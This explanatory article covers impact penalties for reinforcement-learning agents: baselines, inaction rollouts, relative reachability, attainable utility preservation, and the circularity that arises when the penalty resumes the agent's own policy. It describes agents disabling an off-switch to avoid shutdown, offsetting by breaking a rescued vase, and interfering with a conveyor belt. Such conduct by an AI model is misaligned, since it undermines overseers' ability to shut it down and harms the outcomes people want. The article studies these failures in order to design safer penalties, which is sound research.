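# How inaction baselines in impact penalties depend on the agent's own future policy

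## What are a stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout?

Impact penalties are a method in AI safety for discouraging a learning system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The system, called an agent, learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Designers subtract a penalty from that reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world from some reference condition. In the two best-known designs, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), the reference condition can come from a simulated world in which the agent pauses and does nothing. The simulation needs a rule for what the agent does after the pause. If the rule is to carry on as trained, the penalty depends on behaviour that the penalty itself helps to train.

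### Terms from reinforcement learning

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future, making it "a sufficient summary of the past" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

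A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value function of a policy gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state if it follows that policy. The Q-function gives the expected total if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy.

A robot is in a corridor of three squares, with a charger on the right-hand one. It gets a reward of 1 for the move that brings it onto the charger, and then the episode ends. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is "always move right", the value of the middle square is 1, and the value of the left-hand square is 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. If the robot waits on the left-hand square for one step before it starts moving, its return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So the Q-function at that square is 0.9 for moving right and 0.81 for waiting, which means that waiting one step lowers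 the robot's return by 0.09. Doing nothing for one time step is called the no-op and written ∅.

Moving right is also the best the robot can do. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard result that at least one policy maximises the value in every state. Such a policy is called optimal, and its Q-function is the optimal Q-function.

### The side-effects problem

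A reward function covers only what its designers thought of. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The reward contains no term for the vase, so the agent breaks it. Designers could add terms for vases, lamps and so on, but they would never finish the list. Banning all irreversible changes would be too strict, because an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs.

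The remedy that Krakovna and colleagues propose is a price. At every step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ₊₁ is the state that the action has led to, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state with which the designers compare it, d is a measure of the deviation between the two, and β sets how heavily the deviation weighs. With a suitable β the penalty for a broken vase exceeds the little time that the agent saves by taking the short path, while the penalty for broken eggs stays below the large reward for the omelette.

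*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) justifies penalizing change itself on the grounds that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. The paper treats the penalty as a rough approximation of what the designers would want if they could write it all down. Many changes are neutral or good, and the formula alone does not distinguish them from harmful ones. The paper also treats the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight as separate decisions, which makes it easier to trace a fault to its source. Faults involving the simulated pause come mostly from the baseline.

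### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This works where the agent is the only source of change. To show what happens when there are other sources, Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a human at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. It should leave the dish alone. But an eaten dish is a permanent change from the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the human eats it.

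This is called interference, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave a formal test for it. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the impact term remains, and checks whether any policy scores better from the initial state than the default policy, which here means doing nothing. If one does, the design contains an interference incentive. The sushi world with a starting-state baseline fails the test because removing the dish scores better than doing nothing.

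The inaction baseline passes this test. The baseline state is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. An agent that really does nothing is always in that state, so its penalty is zero, and no other policy can do better because the deviation cannot be negative. The human eats the sushi in both the simulated world and the real one, so the meal does not add to the deviation. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an inaction baseline in which the agent was never deployed. Later work uses a series of no-ops instead. Lindner and colleagues note that this is slightly different, because an idle agent can influence its environment just by being present.

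The argument that inaction incurs no penalty holds for a deterministic world, but chance complicates it. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a human walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the human would knock it over, and should not break the vase itself when the human would not. Comparing the agent's behavior with an average over all the outcomes would not distinguish these two cases. The comparison has to use what would have happened on that particular occasion. A programmer can find this in a simulator by fixing the random seed, but it is unclear how to find it anywhere else.

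The inaction baseline has its own fault, which a second conveyor belt example shows. This belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The agent should then leave the vase where it is. In the simulated world where the agent does nothing, however, the vase breaks, so for as long as the real vase is intact, the real world differs from the baseline and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and fifteen steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, the penalty totals 15 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the total is smaller, because the penalty stops once the vase breaks, and the agent keeps the reward it has already earned. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

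*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the same behavior in a robot that rescues wrongly discarded items. The robot saves a vase from disposal, takes the reward and then disposes of the vase anyway. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to designers rewarding the moment the task succeeds and leaving out the consequences that made the task worth doing, so the penalty falls on those consequences. Offsetting could do a different kind of harm over long periods. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that other people may have based decisions on a change the agent made long ago, and would suffer if it were reversed.

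Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the offsetting incentive, and Krakovna's group adopted a variant of it. The simulation branches from the previous state instead of the starting state, so the baseline state s′ₜ is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the baseline has the vase still on the belt, and the agent is penalized once, at the same step as it collects the reward. The next comparison starts with the vase already on the floor. Staying put now matches the baseline and incurs no penalty, so the agent has no ongoing penalty that it could end by breaking the vase. On the sushi belt, the dish moves one square in both the actual and baseline states, so the agent again gains nothing by interfering.

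Turner and colleagues spell out what designers assume with each baseline about how the world comes to be in good order. With the starting state, designers assume that the world was well arranged at the outset. With inaction since the start, they assume that processes already under way would arrange it well. With the stepwise baseline, they assume that such processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, which leaves room for people to react to it. A drawback of the stepwise baseline is that after every step, the altered world becomes the new point of comparison. Designers who use it also assume that a no-op is harmless, which is false for a car on a winding road. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it, and rejects the two older baselines for the reasons above.

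### Measuring the deviation

A baseline state is only half of a comparison. The measure d has to turn two states into a number, and an obvious candidate is the difficulty of getting back from the current state to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E stands for the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor for this purpose alone. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks as the way there grows longer, and is 0 if no policy can get there. With γᵣ = 1 the length of the way ceases to matter, and R becomes the highest probability with which the agent can reach y at all.

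The trouble with using 1 − R(current state; baseline state) as the penalty is that every irreversible act then costs the full amount of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability repairs this by asking about all states instead of one:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state x. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. For example, a world containing only two vases, A and B, has four states: both whole, only A whole, only B whole, and both broken. If γᵣ is 1, the agent can reach all four states when both vases are whole. After breaking A it can reach only two, so relative reachability is 2/4. After breaking both it can reach only one, so relative reachability is 3/4. The cruder measure gives 1 in both cases.

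Attainable utility preservation replaces "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how much reward of various kinds could it still collect?" The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, that is, reward functions that serve only to measure impact and do not set the task. The attainable utility of a state, for a given auxiliary reward, is the most of that reward that the agent could collect from there if it tried. As a deviation between two states, in the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

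d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|, with Vᵣ(s) = max over policies π of Σₖ γᵣᵏ r(sₖ)

where 𝓡 is the set of auxiliary rewards and sₖ is the state that the agent reaches from s after k steps of policy π. Turner and colleagues write the penalty in terms of actions, with the stepwise baseline built in:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each Qᵢ is the optimal Q-function for one auxiliary reward. The designers divide the penalty by SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards make no difference. They then multiply the result by a weight λ and subtract it from the task reward. Loosely speaking, λ expresses how strongly the designers suspect that they got the task reward wrong.

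In the corridor, if reaching the charger is the only auxiliary reward, moving right from the left-hand square carries a penalty of |0.9 − 0.81| = 0.09, or one ninth after division by 0.81. The robot is penalized even though the move makes the charger easier to reach, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value with shutdown in mind. If the designers would switch off an agent that did nothing, hiding from them preserves its ability to collect nearly every kind of reward. Hiding would therefore incur no penalty if only losses counted, but it incurs a large one when any change counts.

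Attainable utility reduces to reachability if each state has its own auxiliary reward, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot collect the same reward twice in an episode. Both measures contain a maximum over policies. To compute R(x; y), we suppose that the agent takes the best available route to y. To compute Qᵢ(s, ∅), we suppose that it takes a single no-op and then pursues auxiliary reward i as well as possible. They therefore describe what the agent could do, and neither formula includes the penalised policy, which is the policy that results from training on task reward minus impact penalty.

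### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise comparison takes place one step after the action, but many effects take longer to appear. Suppose the agent picks up a vase from the floor and puts it on the conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole in both the real world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline starts with the vase already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

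The 2020 paper illustrates the gap with a vase that the agent drops from a high-rise building, but the vase on the belt is a better example for measures that take a maximum over policies. If no policy could catch the falling vase, every state with a whole vase on the balcony would become unreachable at the moment of release, and relative reachability would count the loss immediately. The agent could still take the other vase off the belt. Because the maximum covers policies that do this, the measure treats that vase as safe, whether or not the agent intends to rescue it.

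Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in their own penalty. In their example, the designers will shut the agent down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two time steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. Disabling the switch at the first step should carry a very large penalty. But after a single no-op, the agent can still disable the switch at the second step, and the optimal Q-function includes the value of doing so. They calculate a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

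Designers fix this by comparing two inaction rollouts. An inaction rollout is a simulation that continues from a state with the agent doing nothing (∅) at every step. One rollout starts from the current state and the other from the stepwise baseline state. In effect, designers compare taking the chosen action and then ∅ at every later step with taking ∅ from the beginning. The vase breaks in the rollout from the current state and stays whole on the floor in the rollout from the baseline state. In the off-switch example, the agent keeps running in one rollout and is off in the other.

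It remains to turn two sequences of states into one number. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average of the values along each rollout, with smaller weights for later steps. Write V(s) for the value of a state by whatever yardstick is in use (the reachability of some state x, say, or an attainable utility) and I(s) for the state that follows s when the agent does nothing. The rollout value is

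RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ·V(I(s)) + γ²·V(I(I(s))) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so that in a world where nothing moves RV(s) is simply V(s). In a deterministic world one can compute the sum recursively:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)·V(s) + γ·RV(I(s))

The paper misplaces the closing bracket in this recursion, printing it as RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s) + γ·RV(I(s))), which doesn't match the sum the paper defines.

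For the vase, let V be 1 as long as the agent could still bring about a whole vase on the floor and 0 once the vase has broken, and let γ be 0.9. It is easiest to work backwards:

- Vase broken: V is 0 now and for ever, so RV = 0.
- Vase on the belt, one step from the end: RV = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.
- Vase just placed on the belt, two steps from the end: RV = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.
- Vase on the floor, as in the baseline state: nothing changes, so RV = 1.

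The difference is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, whereas the comparison without rollouts gave 1 − 1 = 0. For a vase that breaks k steps later, the difference is γᵏ, so a later effect counts less than an earlier one but always counts. Coding the recursion as printed, with the misplaced bracket, would give 0.109 for the vase on the belt and about 0.110 for the vase on the floor, so the penalty would be close to zero.

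Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time step instead of taking the average. This is simpler to compute, but it leaves out whatever happens after that step. The vase is whole in both rollouts after one step and broken in one of them after two, so a comparison one step ahead would miss the break.

Even with a complete rollout, the penalty gives the agent no incentive to prevent one kind of delayed effect. In another example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. When the agent opens the door, the rollouts include the broken vase, and the agent is penalized for it in full. One step later, the door is open in the baseline too, so the broken vase is now the default outcome and the agent gets no credit for closing the door behind it. Under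 AUP's absolute difference, the agent would even be penalized a second time, because closing the door departs from that default.

Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. Lindner and colleagues distinguish it from returning the vase to the belt by the role each effect plays in the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo it, whereas keeping the vase safe was the point of the task, so the agent should not undo that. None of the three baselines makes this distinction. Measuring from the start of the episode preserves the incentive to close the door but also brings back the incentive to return the vase to the belt, while the stepwise baseline removes both incentives. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

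The 2020 paper favours going back to a baseline of inaction since the start and giving the task reward in every state where the task remains accomplished, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this will work. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent overlook side effects of the rewarded states, some tasks have no moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its work has a reason to resist being switched off.

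## Whose policy does the simulated agent follow after the pause?

A no-op lasts one time step, but most of the effects that matter come later. To evaluate the pause, designers have to specify a continuation policy, which determines how the simulated agent behaves from the next step onwards. In published designs, the simulated agent does nothing forever, pursues each auxiliary reward as well as it can, waits until the end of a plan, or follows some other policy that the designers fixed in advance. A fifth option is to use the agent's own policy. This is somewhat realistic, since a robot that paused for a second would presumably go back to doing what it had learned to do. It is also the only one of the five options that makes the penalty depend on the policy being trained.

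### A test for circularity

Suppose the designers know the environment completely, with every state, action and transition probability. Before any training, they try to fill in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each cell holds the penalty for taking that action in that state, or the expected penalty if chance is involved. If they can fill in every cell, call the entries P(s, a). The agent then trains on

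r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · P(s, a)

and r′ is a reward function like any other. The penalised task is an ordinary Markov decision process with different numbers in its reward table, so the standard results hold: an optimal policy exists, and all optimal policies have the same value in every state. If the designers cannot fill in a cell until someone tells them which policy the agent will follow, those results no longer apply. Training changes the policy, and the policy changes the table.

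Some baselines need more information than the current state without being circular. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) compares baselines by whether they have the Markov property. The stepwise inaction baseline has it, because designers can compute the baseline state from the previous state alone. The baseline of inaction since the start lacks it, because designers also need to know how many steps have passed. But they can include the time step in the state. The table then needs a row for every combination of state and time step, which designers can still fill in before training. They can do the same with anything else that has already happened. A design is circular only if the penalty depends on the agent's future choices.

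### Doing nothing for ever

In the rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues use for relative reachability, the simulated agent takes the no-op at every step. They define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, so a rollout shows what would happen without the agent. The designers can compute the rollout without knowing what the agent has learned.

The reachability values that relative reachability compares along the rollouts contain a maximum over all possible policies. This maximum is a property of the environment, so relative reachability passes the test even though its values involve policies.

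The agent's own policy enters the definition of the stepwise baseline only through past actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe the baseline state as the result of following the agent's policy for the first t − 1 steps and taking the no-op on step t. The agent has already taken those t − 1 actions when the penalty is computed, and the state where the simulation branches off contains everything about them that still affects the penalty. Suppose one robot lifted a vase off the belt ten steps ago, and another has never touched a vase and finds one on the floor. If the two are now in the same state and put the vase on the belt, both incur the penalty of 0.81 calculated earlier. As with any reward function, their policies determine which cells of the table they visit but don't change the numbers in those cells.

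### The best policy for each auxiliary reward

AUP uses Qᵢ(s, ∅), the value of taking one no-op and then collecting as much of auxiliary reward i as possible. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, so there were 30 continuation policies. Each is optimal for a reward function that the researchers drew at random beforehand, and the agent was not training to follow any of them. Designers who know the environment can compute every Qᵢ. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the penalized reward as defining a new Markov decision process with the same states, actions and transitions, and an agent with a model of the world can compute an optimal policy for it.

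In practice their agent learns the auxiliary Q-functions and the penalized Q-function at the same time, but their convergence proof starts with the auxiliary ones. Each update of an auxiliary Q-function Qᵢ uses auxiliary reward i and the best next action according to Qᵢ itself, so the auxiliary Q-functions converge as in ordinary Q-learning, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The penalty is a sum of differences between auxiliary Q-values, so it converges too. The penalized reward converges next, and then the Q-function that the agent learns from it. For the last 2,000 of the 6,000 training episodes, the agent chose its actions partly by the penalized Q-function, which influenced the experience it gathered. That can change how fast each Qᵢ is learned, but not the value it converges to.

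The simulated agent can even share the real agent's goal without creating a circle. Turner first set out AUP in 2018, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and suggested there that the agent's own task utility might serve as the only auxiliary one. The agent would then pursue its goal while leaving its ability to pursue that goal unchanged. In the corridor, this means that reaching the charger is both the task and the auxiliary reward. Leaving out the division by SCALE to keep the figures simple, moving right costs 0.09 on the left-hand square and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on the middle one. With λ = 6, walking from the left-hand square to the charger is worth

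−6 × 0.09 + 0.9 × (1 − 6 × 0.1) = −0.18

and staying put is worth 0. The trained robot never leaves the left-hand square. The simulated robot behind these figures pauses once and then walks straight to the charger, because it maximizes the task reward with no penalty subtracted. The penalty for the first move is still 0.09, however differently the trained robot behaves.

This depends on keeping the penalty out of the auxiliary calculation. If the designers also subtracted the penalty from the auxiliary rewards, they would need it to compute each Qᵢ, but the penalty is itself computed from the Qᵢ. Such a design would fail the test even though it doesn't use the agent's own policy.

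### How a resumed policy can erase a penalty

The off-switch example from Turner and colleagues, in which the agent has two time steps to disable the switch, shows how much the continuation policy matters. The penalty of 1 comes from the values that the paper gives for two options at the first step:

- Disable the switch now: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- Pause, then disable it: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

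The difference is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 1. With γ = 0.996, the two values are 250 and 249. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with shutdown, but it is only 1 here because the simulated agent pauses, disables the switch one step later and then runs forever.

The figure of 1 doesn't quite match the paper's definition of the reward, which is 1 in every state except shutdown. An agent is still running while it pauses, so it should receive 1 for that step too. Both options are then worth 250, and the penalty is 0. An agent that never touches the switch runs for two steps and receives 1 + 0.996, so the penalty relative to never acting is about 248. With either figure, 1 or 0, the resumed policy removes at least 99 per cent of that penalty.

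The remaining penalty is too small to deter the agent. In the gridworld that Turner and colleagues built for this problem, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal but cannot get there without disabling the switch. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, which wipes out all the auxiliary values and so incurs a penalty of λ. At their default setting of λ = 0.67, the net gain is 0.33. A penalty of 1, divided by a SCALE of 249 and multiplied by 0.67, comes to about 0.003, so the agent still gains by disabling the switch. A penalty of 250 would come to about 0.67, more than the 0.33 gain. These figures use the example's single auxiliary reward. The experiment used 30 random ones, but its results follow the same pattern. The version of AUP without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and above 1 the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

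The version with rollouts left the switch alone at λ = 0.67. Its simulated agent does nothing until the ninth time step, when the designers look up the auxiliary Q-values. By then the agent in the inaction branch has been shut down and can't collect any reward. The rollout combines two continuation policies, no-ops until the ninth step and then the best policy for each auxiliary reward. The designers can still fill in the table as long as it includes the time step, because the wait gets shorter as the ninth step approaches.

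In the version that failed, the simulated agent disabled the switch because that is the best way to collect reward for staying on, and this erased the penalty. The simulated agent was not following the real agent's policy, so it would have disabled the switch even if the real agent had learned to leave it alone.

### The plan so far, then waiting

The 2018 version of AUP used long waits from the outset. Its agent has a model of the world and scores whole plans, meaning sequences of actions. To find the penalty for one action in a plan, the agent simulates two histories. In one, it follows the plan up to and including that action and then does nothing until the plan would have ended. In the other, it stops just before that action and waits for the rest of the time. It then compares what it could attain from the end of each history:

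Penalty(aₖ) = Σᵤ wᵤ · |E[Qᵤ(a₁ … aₖ₋₁, then ∅)] − E[Qᵤ(a₁ … aₖ, then ∅)]|

Here u ranges over a set of utility functions that score histories of actions and observations from 0 to 1. Each u has a fixed weight wᵤ, and Qᵤ is the highest expected score on u that the agent could achieve from that point.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates the rule with a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The comparisons are:

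- For opening the door: "open, wait, wait" against "wait, wait, wait".
- For walking: "open, walk, wait" against "open, wait, wait".
- For sitting down: "open, walk, sit" against "open, walk, wait".

The history that includes one action is also the baseline for the next, so each penalty is measured from the value the previous action left. Suppose there is one utility function with a weight of 1. Its attainable value is 0.5 if the agent waits throughout, 0.6 if it opens the door and waits, 0.4 if it also crosses the room, and 0.4 if it then sits down. The penalties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.3, although the whole plan lowers the value by only 0.1. The sum is larger because the penalties are absolute differences, so a later action cannot cancel the penalty for an earlier one.

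The penalty for an action depends on the plan only through the earlier actions, which determine where the two histories diverge, and the number of actions still to come, which determines how long both histories wait. The later actions themselves make no difference. Opening the door gets the same penalty whether the agent plans to sit on the chair afterwards or to smash it, because the simulated agent does neither. The agent counts the penalty for smashing the chair when it scores that action. The agent cannot choose how long the wait lasts, because at every step it plans to the end of a period that the designers have set. The designers could therefore list the penalty for every combination of history, action and number of steps remaining, so the 2018 version passes the test once the state includes the history and the clock.

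The number of steps remaining can change what the agent does. In one of Turner's gridworlds, the agent has to reach a goal without running over a dog. Stepping into the dog's path and waiting there would have an impact, even if walking straight through would not. The agent held back until near the end of its plan, when the penalty no longer covered the wait that would follow.

The score also includes past penalties. Suppose pressing a button incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the agent expects a gain of 0.5 from it, but the gain never arrives. If each new plan's score included only future penalties, the agent could keep pressing indefinitely. Turner therefore subtracts the penalties the agent has already incurred from the score of every plan except the plan of doing nothing. The score then depends on the agent's history, but still not on its future choices.

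Turner argues for waiting because an agent on standby affects the outside world much as a switched-off agent does. If the penalty already covers the case where the agent stops halfway, people should be able to shut it down in the middle of a plan without causing more impact than they allowed for. But the penalty can miss effects that fade during a long wait, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's abilities. To catch these, Turner proposed calculating a second penalty from attainable utility immediately after the action and using the larger of the two. In this second calculation, the simulated agent pursues each utility function without waiting first, as in the formula that Turner and colleagues later published.

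### Any other policy fixed in advance

Stuart Armstrong generalized the rollout by replacing the no-op with an arbitrary policy π₀. The simulated agent follows π₀ for the same number of steps from the current state and from the baseline state, and the designers compare the results. π₀ can still be doing nothing, but for a self-driving car, the designers might prefer braking gently and staying in lane.

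If the designers fix π₀ before training, they can compute where it leads from any state, so the table is complete before the agent learns anything. They don't have to write π₀ by hand. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it in place of inaction. Training the real agent with AUP would then amount to improving on the simpler policy. This also passes the test, provided the designers freeze the simpler policy first. If they kept replacing it with the latest copy of the agent, every update to the agent would change the penalty.

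### The agent's own policy

Armstrong also mentioned the possibility of setting π₀ to the agent's actual policy, but did not pursue it. To see what this does to the penalty, write Qᵢ^π(s, a) for the amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent would collect if it took action a and then followed its own policy π. The penalty becomes

P_π(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ^π(s, a) − Qᵢ^π(s, ∅)|

and it has a different value for different π. Take the corridor again, with the charger as the auxiliary reward. If the robot has learned always to move right, the penalty for moving right from the left-hand square is 0.09, as before. Suppose instead that it has learned to stay on the left-hand square but to move right from the middle one. Moving right still yields 0.9. After a pause, however, the robot stays where it is and never reaches the charger, which yields 0 and makes the penalty 0.9. The same move from the same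 square costs ten times as much. The designers can't fill in that cell without knowing the trained policy, which in turn depends on the number in the cell, and there may be several policies that are each optimal under the penalty they produce.

Vika's post contains a proposal that also uses the agent's policy. Designers could give the baseline of inaction since the start the Markov property by computing a single penalty at the initial state, comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. Flo, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, objected that the expected penalty would then depend on the complete policy. Designers want the Markov property because it makes standard reinforcement learning methods easier to apply, and Flo did not see how the proposal would help with that. Vika agreed about the reason and suggested picking a random number N, running both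 policies for N steps and comparing the resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires predictions of what follows a no-op. Sampling makes the penalty easier to estimate, but its expected value still depends on the policy, so the proposal fails the test in its current form.

The dependence is easier to remove here than in the corridor, because a rollout of the agent's policy from the initial state is a forecast of what the agent will really do. If p(N) is the probability of picking N, the expected penalty is

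Σ_N p(N) · E[d(s_N; s′_N)]

where s_N is the state after N steps of the agent's policy and s′_N is the state after N steps of inaction. The designers could instead wait until the agent actually reaches step N and subtract p(N) · d(s_N; s′_N) then, with an adjustment for discounting. The expected total would be the same, and with the clock in the state each of these charges is a fixed number that they can put in a table.

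When the agent's policy takes over after a simulated pause, the designers cannot wait to observe what happens and then penalize it. The real robot moves right without pausing, so the course of events in which it pauses and then carries on never takes place. The designers therefore have to take the agent's behavior after the pause from the policy they are still training.

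## What happens if the agent resumes its own policy?

Changing one line of code would make AUP resume the agent's own policy. When Turner and colleagues update an auxiliary Q-value, they use the best next action for that auxiliary reward. If the update instead used the action the agent actually takes next, the penalty would become P_π(s, a), which depends on the agent's policy π.

### Policies that are optimal under their own penalty

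If someone hands the designers a policy π, they can fill in the whole table. The agent's reward is then

r_π(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · P_π(s, a)

and the task is an ordinary Markov decision process again. Write B(π) for the set of policies that are optimal in every state under r_π. A policy is self-consistent if π belongs to B(π), which means that it is optimal under the penalty it produces.

Researchers in other fields have studied the same condition. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems whose deployment changes their surroundings, such as a recommender system that alters what its users want. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, let rewards and transitions depend directly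 on the agent's policy, and call a policy strongly ratifiable if it uses only actions with the highest expected value given that policy. A penalty that resumes the agent's policy is a special case of both frameworks, in which only the reward depends on the policy.

Economics has a version of this problem. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) assumes that people feel gains and losses relative to what they expected, and that their expectations match what they then choose to do. The paper calls this a personal equilibrium. A shopper who expects to buy a coat would feel going without it as a loss, and so may pay a price they would refuse if they had expected to buy nothing. At such a price, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria.

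### A vase with three self-consistent policies

The same thing can happen with an impact penalty, as in this invented example. A robot stands next to a vase. At each step it can break the vase or do nothing. Breaking the vase earns a one-time task reward of 1, and nothing else earns task reward. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that ends with the vase intact. The discount factor is 0.9, the penalty weight λ is 0.2, and for now the penalty is not divided by SCALE.

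If the robot breaks the vase now, it collects no auxiliary reward. If it pauses, the vase survives the current step, and what happens next depends on the robot's policy. Suppose the policy breaks the vase with probability p at each step. The vase is still intact k steps after the pause with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected discounted number of intact steps is

D(p) = 1 + 0.9(1 − p) + 0.9²(1 − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

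The penalty for breaking the vase is D(p) − 0, and breaking it is worth 1 − 0.2 · D(p) overall. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

| What the robot does after the pause | D(p) | Weighted penalty | Net value of breaking now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase at once (p = 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Break |
| Breaks it with probability 1/9 per step | 5 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| Never breaks it (p = 0) | 10 | 2 | −1 | Leave it |

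All three policies are self-consistent. A robot that would break the vase anyway removes only one vase-step by breaking it now, so the penalty is small and breaking is worthwhile. A robot that would never break it faces a penalty ten times as large and leaves it alone. At p = 1/9 the penalty cancels the reward, so the robot is indifferent between the two actions and can break the vase with that probability. Any other p strictly between 0 and 1 is inconsistent, because the robot should break the vase at once if p is above 1/9 and never break it if p is below 1/9.

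Bell and colleagues find the same pattern in a coordination game where the opponent draws actions from the agent's own policy, so the agent is in effect coordinating with a simulation of itself. Both players get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

Adjusting λ is of limited help, because both policies are self-consistent for every λ between 0.1 and 1. Breaking at once is self-consistent whenever λ is at most 1, and never breaking is self-consistent whenever λ is at least 0.1. For a general discount factor γ, the range runs from 1 − γ to 1, so it is wider for more patient agents. At the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, it would run from 0.004 to 1.

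The fixed continuation policies give one answer at λ = 0.2. In the inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues, the simulated robot does nothing for ever and the vase survives. The best policy for the auxiliary reward also leaves the vase alone. Either way D is 10, breaking has a net value of −1, and the robot's only optimal policy is to leave the vase intact. (In the off-switch example the auxiliary-optimal continuation had the opposite effect, because there the harmful act was the best way to collect the auxiliary reward.)

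Dividing by SCALE removes the circularity in this example, but only because breaking the vase destroys everything the auxiliary reward measures. SCALE is the auxiliary value of pausing, which is D(p) here, so the divided penalty is D(p)/D(p) = 1 for every policy. If there is a second vase on a shelf the robot cannot reach, and the auxiliary reward counts intact vases, the second vase adds 10 to the value of both options. The divided penalty becomes D(p)/(D(p) + 10), which is 1/11 for the robot that would break the first vase anyway and 1/2 for the robot that never would. Both policies are then self-consistent for every λ between 2 and 11.

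### Choosing by total score

If there are several self-consistent policies, designers might compare how much each one earns under its own penalty and pick the highest. Mandal and colleagues call the policy with the highest such score performatively optimal. In the single-vase example, never breaking the vase scores 0 and breaking it at once scores 0.8, which no other per-step probability of breaking beats. The worst score, about −0.14, comes from a probability of roughly 0.04 per step, because the robot then sometimes breaks a vase that would probably have lasted a long time.

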